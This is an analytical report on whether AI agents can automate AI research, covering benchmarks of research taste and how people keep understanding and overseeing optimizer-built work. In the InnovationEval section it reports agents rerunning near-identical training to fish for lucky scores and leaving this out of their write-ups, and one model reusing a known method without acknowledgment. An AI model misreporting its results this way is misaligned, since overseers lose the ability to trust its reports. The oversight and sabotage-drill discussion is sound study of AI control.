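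Researchers have started training language models to predict the results of untested ideas. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, along with the experiments that showed which idea did better. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for looking up related papers. It then picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while frontier models without this training did no better than guessing. On a set of language-processing ideas, the trained system was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for 25 human experts. The system was also right 64% of the time on unpublished ideas.

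So at least part of taste can be learned from a record of past results, and experts seem to be surprisingly bad at this part when all they have is a written description. The system was a general model trained for one narrow job, like the models inside evolutionary code search. Its main weakness is that it learned from papers, which mostly report ideas that worked. AI companies could instead train on the logs of their own experiments, which include the failures.

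Even a mediocre predictor would be valuable if ideas were plentiful. Suppose that the true quality of ideas and the predictor's scores both follow bell curves. If the predictor picks the better of two ideas with probability *P*, the correlation between its scores and true quality is

correlation = sin(π · (P − ½))

The highest-scoring of 100 ideas will on average exceed the mean quality by about 2.5 standard deviations multiplied by the correlation between score and quality.

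| Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with true quality | Typical quality of the top-scoring idea out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Average |
| 60% | 0.31 | Better than 78% of ideas |
| 64% | 0.43 | Better than 86% |
| 77% | 0.75 | Better than 97% |

A company could rank its ideas this way and properly test only the top few, much as the chip-layout search ran full routing only on selected candidates. The calculation assumes that the ideas weren't written to score well with the predictor. A system trained to write high-scoring proposals would soon learn to exploit the predictor's errors, making a high score much weaker evidence that an idea is good.

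Training can also improve the proposals themselves. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to propose research like what scientists later published. In blind comparisons, annotators chose these proposals about as often as ones derived from human papers. But all the annotators agreed in only 7 to 12% of the comparisons, so the near-even split may be partly because they couldn't tell which proposals were better.

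*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) has the more modest aim of predicting one researcher's preferences. Each method tested gets 15 of the researcher's choices between proposals and must predict 10 more. With seven researchers, there are only 70 test pairs. A tool like this could sort a long list of proposals for a researcher, but it would also learn the researcher's mistakes.

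### Choosing experiments when the score is fixed

The rise in speedup from about 3 to 52 times in Anthropic's training-speed test is weak evidence about Claude's research taste, because Claude could rewrite the code, time it and try again, so a poor choice did little harm.

Prime Intellect's tests on the nanoGPT speedrun give more insight into how agents choose experiments. Agents based on 18 models attempted the version of the contest that counts training steps, in 153 runs. They started from a method that takes 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Each run had eight chips for up to about eight days. The agents had no internet access and knew only that a better method existed. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%.

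Almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline tests three times, and eight times only when their estimate of the noise justified it. They also retried failed ideas after the rest of the method had changed. Opus 5 beat its own best result by returning to a setting it had already tried to tune. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that improved results together, though each change made them worse alone.

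Part of this skill is ordinary statistics. Suppose a change improves the result by 1%, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1%. An agent that compares one run with the change against one run without it will see the change do worse about 24% of the time. With three runs of each, the risk falls to 11%, and with eight it falls to 2%. A narrow tool could calculate how many repeats a test needs and stop an agent from rejecting an idea too early. Deciding which old failures deserve another try is harder to reduce to a formula, because it helps to understand why each one failed.

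The results vary a lot between runs. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours of agent time, or 8% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so the scores show what a model can achieve on a good attempt.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated the choice of experiments from the ability to code them. The model under test plays the researcher, which designs each experiment and interprets the results, while the same coding agent does the programming for every model. There are eight problems typical of frontier AI research, and each attempt may use up to 40 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same problems, and used the best expert attempt on each one as the baseline. The measure is

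experimental taste = computation the expert needed / computation the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 chip-hours to get as far as an expert gets in 40. For work like this, if labour is abundant and the supply of experiments limits research, choosing experiments that well is worth as much as having 2.3 times the computing power. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37.

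The trend is also hard to interpret. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores did not accelerate, and kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both can happen if scores rise slowly towards the end of an attempt. Suppose each doubling of computation adds 5 points, and an expert reaches 60 points after 40 chip-hours. A model that is always 5 points ahead reaches 60 after 20 chip-hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2, although it finishes with only 65. The multiplier is the right figure for someone who wants to save computation, but it can make a small lead in the quality of the results look much bigger.

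TasteVal is the best evidence that AI can choose the next experiment as well as an expert can, but it doesn't establish that choosing well requires a general researcher. People chose the problem and the score, and the model only decided what to test. All the models that made this decision were general ones, though, so TasteVal can't show how well a specialised predictor would do.

### Leaving more decisions to the agent

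In Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, people chose only the problem and the score. Agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. The comparison favoured the agents because they worked for 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people would work in a week. The score also had a known minimum and maximum, so the agents could always tell how much room for improvement was left, which researchers seldom know.

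Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can steer an investigation in progress. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, took a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work before the detour and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were rated better 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had raised this to 64%.

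These figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% on the first kind of moment and 20% on the second, Mythos Preview would match the researchers overall only if they went wrong at about 68% of all such moments. The judge was also from the same model family as the models it assessed, so it may have favoured their way of working.

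The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the moments and the method of judging stayed the same. It suggests Claude is becoming more useful as an adviser. Someone would still have to recognise when to take its advice, because always following it would replace many good decisions with worse ones.

### Inventing a method

Agents have done much worse when the task was to invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asks agents to match a recent human discovery they have never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to try to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one.

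On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training considerably, and at equal training time the legitimate part of its gain was only 15%. Even this seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The agents had a score, so the lack of one can't explain these failures. Chips weren't obviously the problem either, since Fable 5's best speedrun attempt used roughly 1,600 chip-hours, about half of what it had here. But a post-training experiment probably takes longer than a speedrun test, so the agents could learn less from each hour. Many small improvements can also add up to a good speedrun result, while SDPO was a single idea that had to be both new and effective.

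Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They reran almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and their transcripts show they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People therefore had to check all of the work, which uses up some of the time an automated researcher is supposed to save.

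Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but still couldn't match the original. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It abandoned an idea already known to work, which is the mistake the weaker models made in the speedrun.

InnovationEval has so far used only one discovery, so a different one might have given a very different result. SDPO is also a demanding standard because it was chosen for having succeeded, and many human teams trying to invent a post-training method in the same period would presumably have failed too. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same baseline, chips and deadline.

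### Answering an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also removed the fixed score. They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and whether people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has seen before. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of chips to answer each paper's main question and write up the results. The original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

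They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But when those hypotheses ran into difficulty, the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches in its first 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work.

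Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. That reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to start again.

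To check whether the software around the model caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. Most of them recurred, although this agent overspent instead. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on testing hypotheses and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores, because the agents' own reviewer also rejected the papers.

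The experiments suggest that agents are better at coming up with ideas than at interpreting bad results. In the speedrun, Fable 5 could recover from mistakenly rejecting an idea because another test was easy to run and the score showed whether the idea had worked. The agents working on open questions could not correct mistakes this way, and a few weak experiments on the first day could determine the rest of the project.

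### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

A company without enough chips to test all its ideas also has to choose between whole projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with up to four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

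At first, one researcher's preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences held with strong confidence after the discussion. The final test kept only the 92 pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The team estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer for these pairs 77% of the time.

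Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But the Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol results suggest that a model can be good at general agent tasks without being good at judging proposals.

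Each proposal answered a question in a prompt, and the instructions were not to judge proposals by how well they answered it. Some of the failure seems to come from the models doing so anyway, preferring the proposal that followed the prompt more closely even when researchers thought the other was better research. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs right, well below chance. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the same-prompt pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of what looks like poor taste is a bias that developers could probably train away.

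A reader objected in a comment on *TASTE* that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a proper chance to think. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote fairly little and couldn't search the web. A more basic problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that was right to disagree with the researchers would have lost marks.

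Other tests use different substitutes for an idea's true value. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how quickly papers will gather citations. Models do this badly, but the benchmark's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of taste. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers' soundness ratings for 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submissions to a machine-learning conference. Such ratings are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

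*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals, which six AI models wrote based on the literature up to 2025, with papers from 2026. The models often identified the problems that a field would work on, but rarely the specific approaches it would take. This measure could penalise a brilliant idea that nobody else had, but most of the AI ideas that no human paper shared were probably weak, since experts rated them lowest in a blind review.

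In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), which covers political economy, the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *IdeaTaste*, by contrast, the models were good at general directions and poor at specific approaches. The difference may come from the field or from how the tests define a good question. Either way, it is too early to say that AI is good and bad at the same parts of taste in every science.

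### Whether training can supply taste

Anthropic suggests that taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, like explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, which models used to do badly. Many researchers disagree. They think taste comes from seeing how projects turn out over years, and that training can't supply it because the results are too few and arrive too slowly. Anthropic accepts that this could be true of the judgement that makes a researcher great, and that acquiring such judgement might take a new kind of model.

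Judgement is hard to measure without many results. It takes roughly 150 to 200 decisions with known outcomes to tell reliably whether someone is right 60% of the time or just guessing. If each outcome required a three-month training run, a company doing one run at a time would need about 40 years or more. Teaching a model to judge would normally take many more examples than measuring its existing judgement.

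But a company can also learn from runs that are less than full size. At 40 chip-hours each, the limit in TasteVal, 200 small attempts would take 8,000 chip-hours, which is trivial for a frontier company. Small-scale work therefore provides plenty of feedback on choosing the next experiment, and the improvement on TasteVal is what one would expect if training can supply that skill. Slow feedback is a much bigger worry for choosing questions and for predicting which new ideas will still work at full size.

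Developers might avoid the delay by using an AI judge. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer that reliably recognised good research could provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Their reviewer's many rejections are encouraging, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The early reviews were also too lenient, and most rated a weak paper as just short of acceptable. A model trained against such a judge might learn to write papers that only seem sound, so developers would have to keep checking the judge against real results.

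In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the study, expect that if its findings hold up, agents will improve rapidly on tasks that are easy to check, such as making existing systems more efficient. They don't think those gains would lead to broad self-improvement, but they leave open whether targeted training could fix the weaknesses they found. A verdict of "reject" doesn't show partial progress, so agents could get much better at open-ended research for several generations before an expert accepted one of their papers, and the improvement would then look sudden.

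If models can learn research taste through training, narrow tools could take over more of the research. A predictor trained on past experiments could quickly estimate which ideas are worth testing, and a search program could use those estimates as a fixed score for part of what is now an open-ended choice. People would still have to choose the questions and notice when the predictor stopped being reliable, for example after a new architecture made the old results irrelevant. General agents would benefit from the same training, and they could also act on their predictions without waiting for a person.

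If feedback is too scarce, it would mainly limit narrow predictors, which need many examples of the same kind of decision. People develop research taste from a few dozen projects, presumably because they can also draw on knowledge from elsewhere, including reasons why an experiment failed. An AI that learned as efficiently would probably have to be general. But current general agents don't seem to learn that well from their own projects, so for now people would have to keep choosing the questions whichever kind of AI they used.

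A version of TasteVal could test how much choosing experiments depends on generality. The coding agent and the problems would stay the same, but a trained predictor would replace the researcher and choose from a list of experiments written by people. If the predictor did nearly as well as Opus 5.5, a company could get most of the benefit of good experimental choices without a general researcher. If it did badly, the next step would be to have a general model write the list and the predictor choose from it. That would show whether the difficulty lay in thinking of good experiments or in choosing between them.

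## Whether people who direct optimizers still understand what is built

If people chose the research questions and left the searching to optimizers, they would know what they were trying to achieve. But they might still end up with chips, kernels and training methods that nobody could explain.

People who direct an optimizer may understand the product, the process and the direction to different degrees. They understand the product if they know why a solution works. They understand the process if they know how the solution came about, including what the search tried and which change made the difference. They understand the direction if they know what the work is for and why they chose that goal over others. An engineer who sets up an overnight search for a faster kernel understands the direction well because she wrote the scoring function. She probably knows little about the process, since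 the search tested thousands of candidates without her. Whether she understands the product depends on how easy the winning code is to follow.

### Solutions that people can read

Google's scheduling software has to choose a machine for every job in the company's data centres. AlphaEvolve's rule for this first works out what share of a machine's free processor capacity the job would use, *c*, and what share of its free memory, *m*. It then calculates

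score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the machine with the highest score normally gets the job. Three imaginary machines show how it behaves.

| Machine | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.25 | −5.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −2.2 |

The ratios add up to 2 when the job would use equal shares of both resources, and to more when the shares differ. The job would take most of Machine B's free memory and leave processor capacity that few other jobs could use, so B does badly. Machine C beats A because it has more room.

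Anyone who can read the formula can predict which machine will get a job. They can also see that it might fail on a job that needs no processor capacity, because it would divide by zero. But they can't tell from the formula why it suits Google's workloads better than other formulas do. Many packing rules fill the fullest suitable machine first, while this one tends to favor emptier machines. The evidence that it works better comes from a simulator and from measurements after Google started using it.

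Novikov and colleagues list the advantages of readable code: it is interpretable, predictable, and easy to debug and deploy. Google had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have encoded the rule in a neural network's parameters, where people couldn't easily read it. The code also performed better than that approach. The formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but can't send a job to a machine that can't run it. The published formula is good evidence against the claim in *ResearchEVO* (2026), a paper about another system for automated discovery, that AlphaEvolve's scheduling improvement is a black box.

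AlphaEvolve's edit to a TPU circuit was readable for a similar reason. The system wrote it in Verilog, the standard language of chip designers, so they could follow it line by line and check that the circuit still did the same calculation. A year later, Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describing an AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. Designers can still work through a counterintuitive circuit if it is written in a language they know, although it will take longer.

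### Solutions that nobody can fully explain

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) explains that the search could go beyond conventional design methods. The search tested each candidate on a chip that software can rewire, playing half-second bursts of both tones and scoring how well the output distinguished them. It could use 100 of the chip's cells in any way that raised the score. Thompson provided no clock, the regular signal that keeps the parts of most digital circuits in step.

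The final circuit worked almost perfectly and was considerably smaller than a conventional design, but it performed worse on another chip of the same model. Heating or cooling the chip changed the frequencies the circuit could distinguish. Some cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet the output became less reliable when Thompson disabled them.

The circuit had to respond to the length of each pulse in the incoming signal, which was 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. Later tests showed that all its measurable activity stopped within 0.02 microseconds of the start of a pulse. Yet its output was correct within 0.2 microseconds of the pulse's end, so something must have recorded the pulse's length while the circuit was inactive. Neither simulations nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The best guess was that electric charge slowly built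 up or drained away somewhere in the chip.

Thompson always fully understood the goal of the search, because he had chosen the tones and the score. He understood the resulting circuit only in part, but this was still useful. The tests showed that each pulse returned the circuit to the same stable state, so it was very unlikely to drift slowly towards failure. The history of the search also helped, because the earliest ancestor that responded to frequency used a cruder form of the same mechanism. Companies that keep detailed records of their searches may therefore be able to recover some understanding of a product from those records.

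The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* describes a recent example, in which deep learning designed wireless chips with unusual circuit patterns that were often more efficient than existing ones. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," said the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton University. People set the required performance and could measure whether a chip achieved it, but, as with Thompson's circuit, they did not know why the result worked.

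AlphaEvolve has also produced a result that is hard to explain. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications, and using it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs only 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The method is a long table of coefficients, which does nothing to explain why 48 multiplications are enough. *ResearchEVO* objects that no human can explain why the method is optimal, but AlphaEvolve's developers never claimed that 48 was the smallest possible number. A computer can easily check the method by combining the 48 products as the table prescribes and comparing the result with 4,096 known numbers.

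People know a good deal about how this method came about but little about why it exists. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searched for the coefficients in the table, and people can read those edits. One adds random noise so that the search doesn't settle too early, and another penalises coefficients that aren't whole or half numbers.

### Recovering an explanation afterwards

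About a month after Google announced the 48-multiplication method, the mathematicians Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic transformed it into a version that needs no complex numbers. This made the method simpler and more widely useful but didn't explain it.

Researchers got further with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026), Lance Fortnow reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which people could follow more easily.

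Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert to certify it. An expert must follow a proof to certify it, but a computer can confirm that a result is true without anyone understanding it.

Most results in AI R&D won't be studied as closely as the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was. Many experts wanted to know why that famous hypothesis was false, and they could rework the steps of the proof. A kernel that saves 1% of a company's computing costs is usually secret, and few people would spend a week finding out why it is fast. Some results also contain no argument that anyone could simplify, as with the settings of Thompson's chip.

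### When code arrives faster than people can read it

People might lose track of what they have built even if every solution is readable. Matej Balog of Google DeepMind told VentureBeat that AlphaEvolve's algorithms can run to hundreds of lines, which are much harder to follow than the scheduling formula. Reviewing the whole search would take even longer. Google Cloud quotes engineers at Klarna, whose search explored nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found rewrites "no engineer would have tried". At ten minutes each, reading all the programs would take about 1,000 hours. Klarna only needed to understand the winner, but someone who wanted to know why the others lost would have little hope of finding out by reading them.

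The problem is greater with general coding agents, because people keep most of the code these agents write. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once its engineers were merging eight times as much code as before. If checking one engineer's weekly output used to take 8 hours, checking eight times as much with the same care would take 64. An engineer who did nothing but review code for 40 hours a week could keep up with only five times the former output, and the rest would have to wait or get a quicker review.

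Better code reduces the need for review, but perhaps not by enough. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. At equal quality, eight times as much code contains about eight times as many mistakes. Even if the automated reviewer caught a third of them and people's reviews stayed as thorough as before, which is optimistic, about 5.3 times as many would still get through. But many of the extra lines may be in tools where a bug does little harm.

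One Anthropic employee hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A third missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of one another, such as help with a script, because each one created some "mutual awareness". Claude is faster at these tasks, but people who no longer ask each other for help may know less about what the rest of the company is doing. These are a few individuals' impressions, and Anthropic chose which ones to publish.

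Outputs other than code also pile up. CSET describes an employee of a frontier company who was using internal AI tools to generate about 1,000 reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have built. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 250 hours. A mistake in one may be harder to trace than a bug in a program, because it would appear later as odd behaviour in a model that had trained on thousands of other tasks.

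### What trials reveal about developers' understanding

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether using AI affects what programmers understand, which METR's timed trials of AI coding tools didn't test. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers short tasks with a code library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used. The group with AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the group without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill that reviewers of AI-written code most need. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

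Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left the coding to it averaged under 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

*Echoes of AI* (Markus Borg and colleagues, 2025) studied the code rather than the people who wrote it. The experiment involved 151 people, mostly professionals. Some developers added a feature to a web application with AI and some without. Other developers then extended that code without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not AI had helped write the code they started from.

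The two results are compatible, because AI-assisted code can be as easy for a stranger to pick up as any other code even though the person who produced it has learned less. When people wrote all the code, at least one person had once worked out what each part did. A company that delegates the writing to AI loses that by default and has to assign someone to learn each part that matters. Both trials used small tasks and tools much weaker than today's, so neither establishes what happens after years of work on one large system.

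### What companies could track

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They argue that the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets, matters most. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of careful review a month and gets 80. If automation raised the need to 200 hours and better tools let reviewers do the equivalent of 150, the gap would grow from 20 hours to 50 even though oversight had nearly doubled.

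Automation can make AI research easier or harder for people to oversee. AI leaves detailed logs, and companies can monitor it continuously, which human staff wouldn't tolerate. It could also take over routine work, giving researchers more time for review. But its results may be harder to follow, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Companies may also employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that lets them notice when something is wrong.

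Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, and several of them concern oversight directly.

| Measure | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | The share of hours they spend reviewing AI's work | Hours don't reveal how carefully people read |
| Defects in past work | How many AI outputs had faults, and how thoroughly people had reviewed them | Some faults stay hidden, and experts may disagree about what counts as one |
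| High-stakes decisions | How far AI influenced choices such as starting a large training run | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take without approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Sabotage drills | How often monitoring catches an AI that has instructions to sabotage research | Such an AI may behave differently from one that misbehaves unprompted |

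They consider defect records the most laborious oversight measure to collect, but these records would probably be the most informative, since they show what each level of review achieves. A random sample would be enough for a rough estimate. If experts examined 300 randomly chosen changes and found no serious fault, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes had one. With 10,000 changes a month, that could still mean up to 100 seriously faulty changes each month.

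None of the 14 measures directly tests whether people understand what is built. A company could test this by picking a component at random and asking the person responsible for it to predict how it would respond to an unusual input, or to repair a planted fault without AI. It would have to repeat the tests regularly, because the results could change within months.

CSET drew up its own list of indicators at a closed workshop of company researchers, policy experts and forecasters in July 2025. Participants expected more automation to leave people with fewer results they could read and less time to read them. The list includes how often people review or intervene in AI's work, how many improvements would earn an AI first authorship, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. The first indicator can be ambiguous. Anthropic's staff correct and redirect Claude less often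 than they did a year ago, even on the hardest tasks. Better work by Claude could explain this trend, but so could reviewers who had stopped paying attention. Records of defects could help distinguish the two.

Outsiders see only what companies choose to publish. CSET suggests a two-tier system in which companies give sensitive details to the government and a more general account to the public. Workshop participants mostly wanted more transparency but disagreed about whether to make it compulsory. Legal requirements could make companies more guarded about what they now share informally, and could leave them reporting figures that no longer matter.

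### Autonomy, or the form and pace of the output

How well people understand what AI builds may depend on the form of the output and how fast it arrives. People who worry about autonomous researchers often assume instead that understanding disappears as AI acts more independently.

AlphaEvolve provides a rough test of whether autonomy makes results harder to understand, because it had about the same autonomy in its scheduling and matrix projects. In both, people chose the problem and the score, and the search then ran unattended. The scheduling project led to a formula that is easy to follow, while the matrix project led to a table that is easy to check but hard to explain. The form of the output can account for this difference, but autonomy can't. Thompson's search had no general knowledge and did not choose its goal, yet its product was the hardest of all to understand. A modern coding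 agent makes far more decisions for itself, but it usually writes in ordinary programming languages that people can read.

Autonomy still has effects of its own. Agents that don't wait for approval produce more, and the larger volume is harder to manage. The quiz scores suggest that people also learn by taking part. An engineer who approves each step learns something about the process, and loses that chance to learn when the approvals stop, even if the finished code looks the same.

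The choice between an agent and a narrow optimizer matters most for who sets the direction of research. An agent that picks its own questions may be weeks into a project before anyone learns what it is pursuing. With a narrow optimizer, people pick the questions, at least as far as the score captures what they want. Drexler's proposal that people guide and monitor research from outside its fastest loop would also keep them in control of the direction, but it wouldn't ensure that they understood what was built.

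Rapid progress may not be enough to push people out of AI research either. In one scenario from CSET's workshop, AI automates a growing share of the work until human involvement and understanding fall towards zero. In another, called the "expanding pie", progress may be just as rapid, but people keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so they stay at the centre of the research. The scenarios show that the same pace of progress could leave people with different levels of understanding, though neither is a forecast.

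### What it costs to keep up

The easiest remedy is to have AI explain its own work. With every change, the agent could explain what the change does, why it works and what else it tried. This would help people most in understanding the process. The danger is that an explanation may be convincing but wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can be misleading, or made up afterwards as a justification. One safeguard would be to give the explanation to only some reviewers, then ask all of them how the system will behave in 20 unusual cases. If the reviewers who saw the explanation don't make better predictions, it hasn't helped them understand the system. These tests would use up some of the expert time that the explanations were meant to save.

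Machine-checked proofs remove the need to trust an explanation, and less formal checks can partly remove it. For example, tests and expert review let people rely on AlphaEvolve's faster version of FlashAttention, even though they would rarely want to read the code. AlphaEvolve edited low-level instructions produced by a compiler, a program that translates code for the chip. Novikov and colleagues note that engineers don't usually edit these instructions. Automatic tests compared each edited version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. This works because "gives the same output as before" is a precise requirement. Nobody can yet write an equally precise requirement for a mix of training data that makes a model more helpful. Even when people can state a requirement formally, someone has to check that the statement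 matches what they intended.

Companies could also insist on readable solutions. Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*, based on an interview with one of DeepMind's research leaders, reports that engineers prefer readable code to neural networks even when the code performs slightly worse. The scheduling formula shows that a readable solution can involve no loss of performance. For the wireless chips, insisting on readability might sacrifice the whole benefit, since Sengupta credits their random-looking structures with performance that was previously out of reach. Thompson's search would never have found its tiny circuit if he had made it follow the usual rules of digital design.

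The search can be designed to favour clear programs. *ResearchEVO* keeps changes to a program's logic separate from changes to its structure, so that each improvement can be traced to one or the other. Its developers say this makes their results easy to interpret, though they are judging their own system. One result, a method for correcting errors in quantum computers, depends on four yes-or-no properties that physicists can check. A simpler approach is to lower the score slightly for every extra line of code, but an optimizer would then favour short programs, which can be cryptic.

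People don't need to understand everything equally well. Programmers already rely on machine code they never read, because compilers translate programs by fixed rules and rarely make mistakes. People could also rely on a well-tested kernel without reading it. An AI agent interpreting a vague request is much less predictable than a compiler, so it would make sense for people to focus their reading on work that is hard to test and affects everything built on it, such as training data and the rewards used in post-training.

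The most direct remedy is to accept no more work than people can review. In the earlier example, engineers who only reviewed work could handle five times the former output, so a company capable of eight times would give up three eighths of what it could produce. That would be a large sacrifice if its competitors carried on at full speed. CSET expects competitive pressure to make AI developers automate as fast as they can, even if they regret the loss of oversight.

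## When a chain of narrow tools becomes an autonomous research agent

A company under competitive pressure could start with several narrow research tools, have a person check the output of each, and drop the checks one at a time as the tools improve. It might gradually replace its researchers with an autonomous system without anyone deciding to build one.

### A pipeline with a person at every handover

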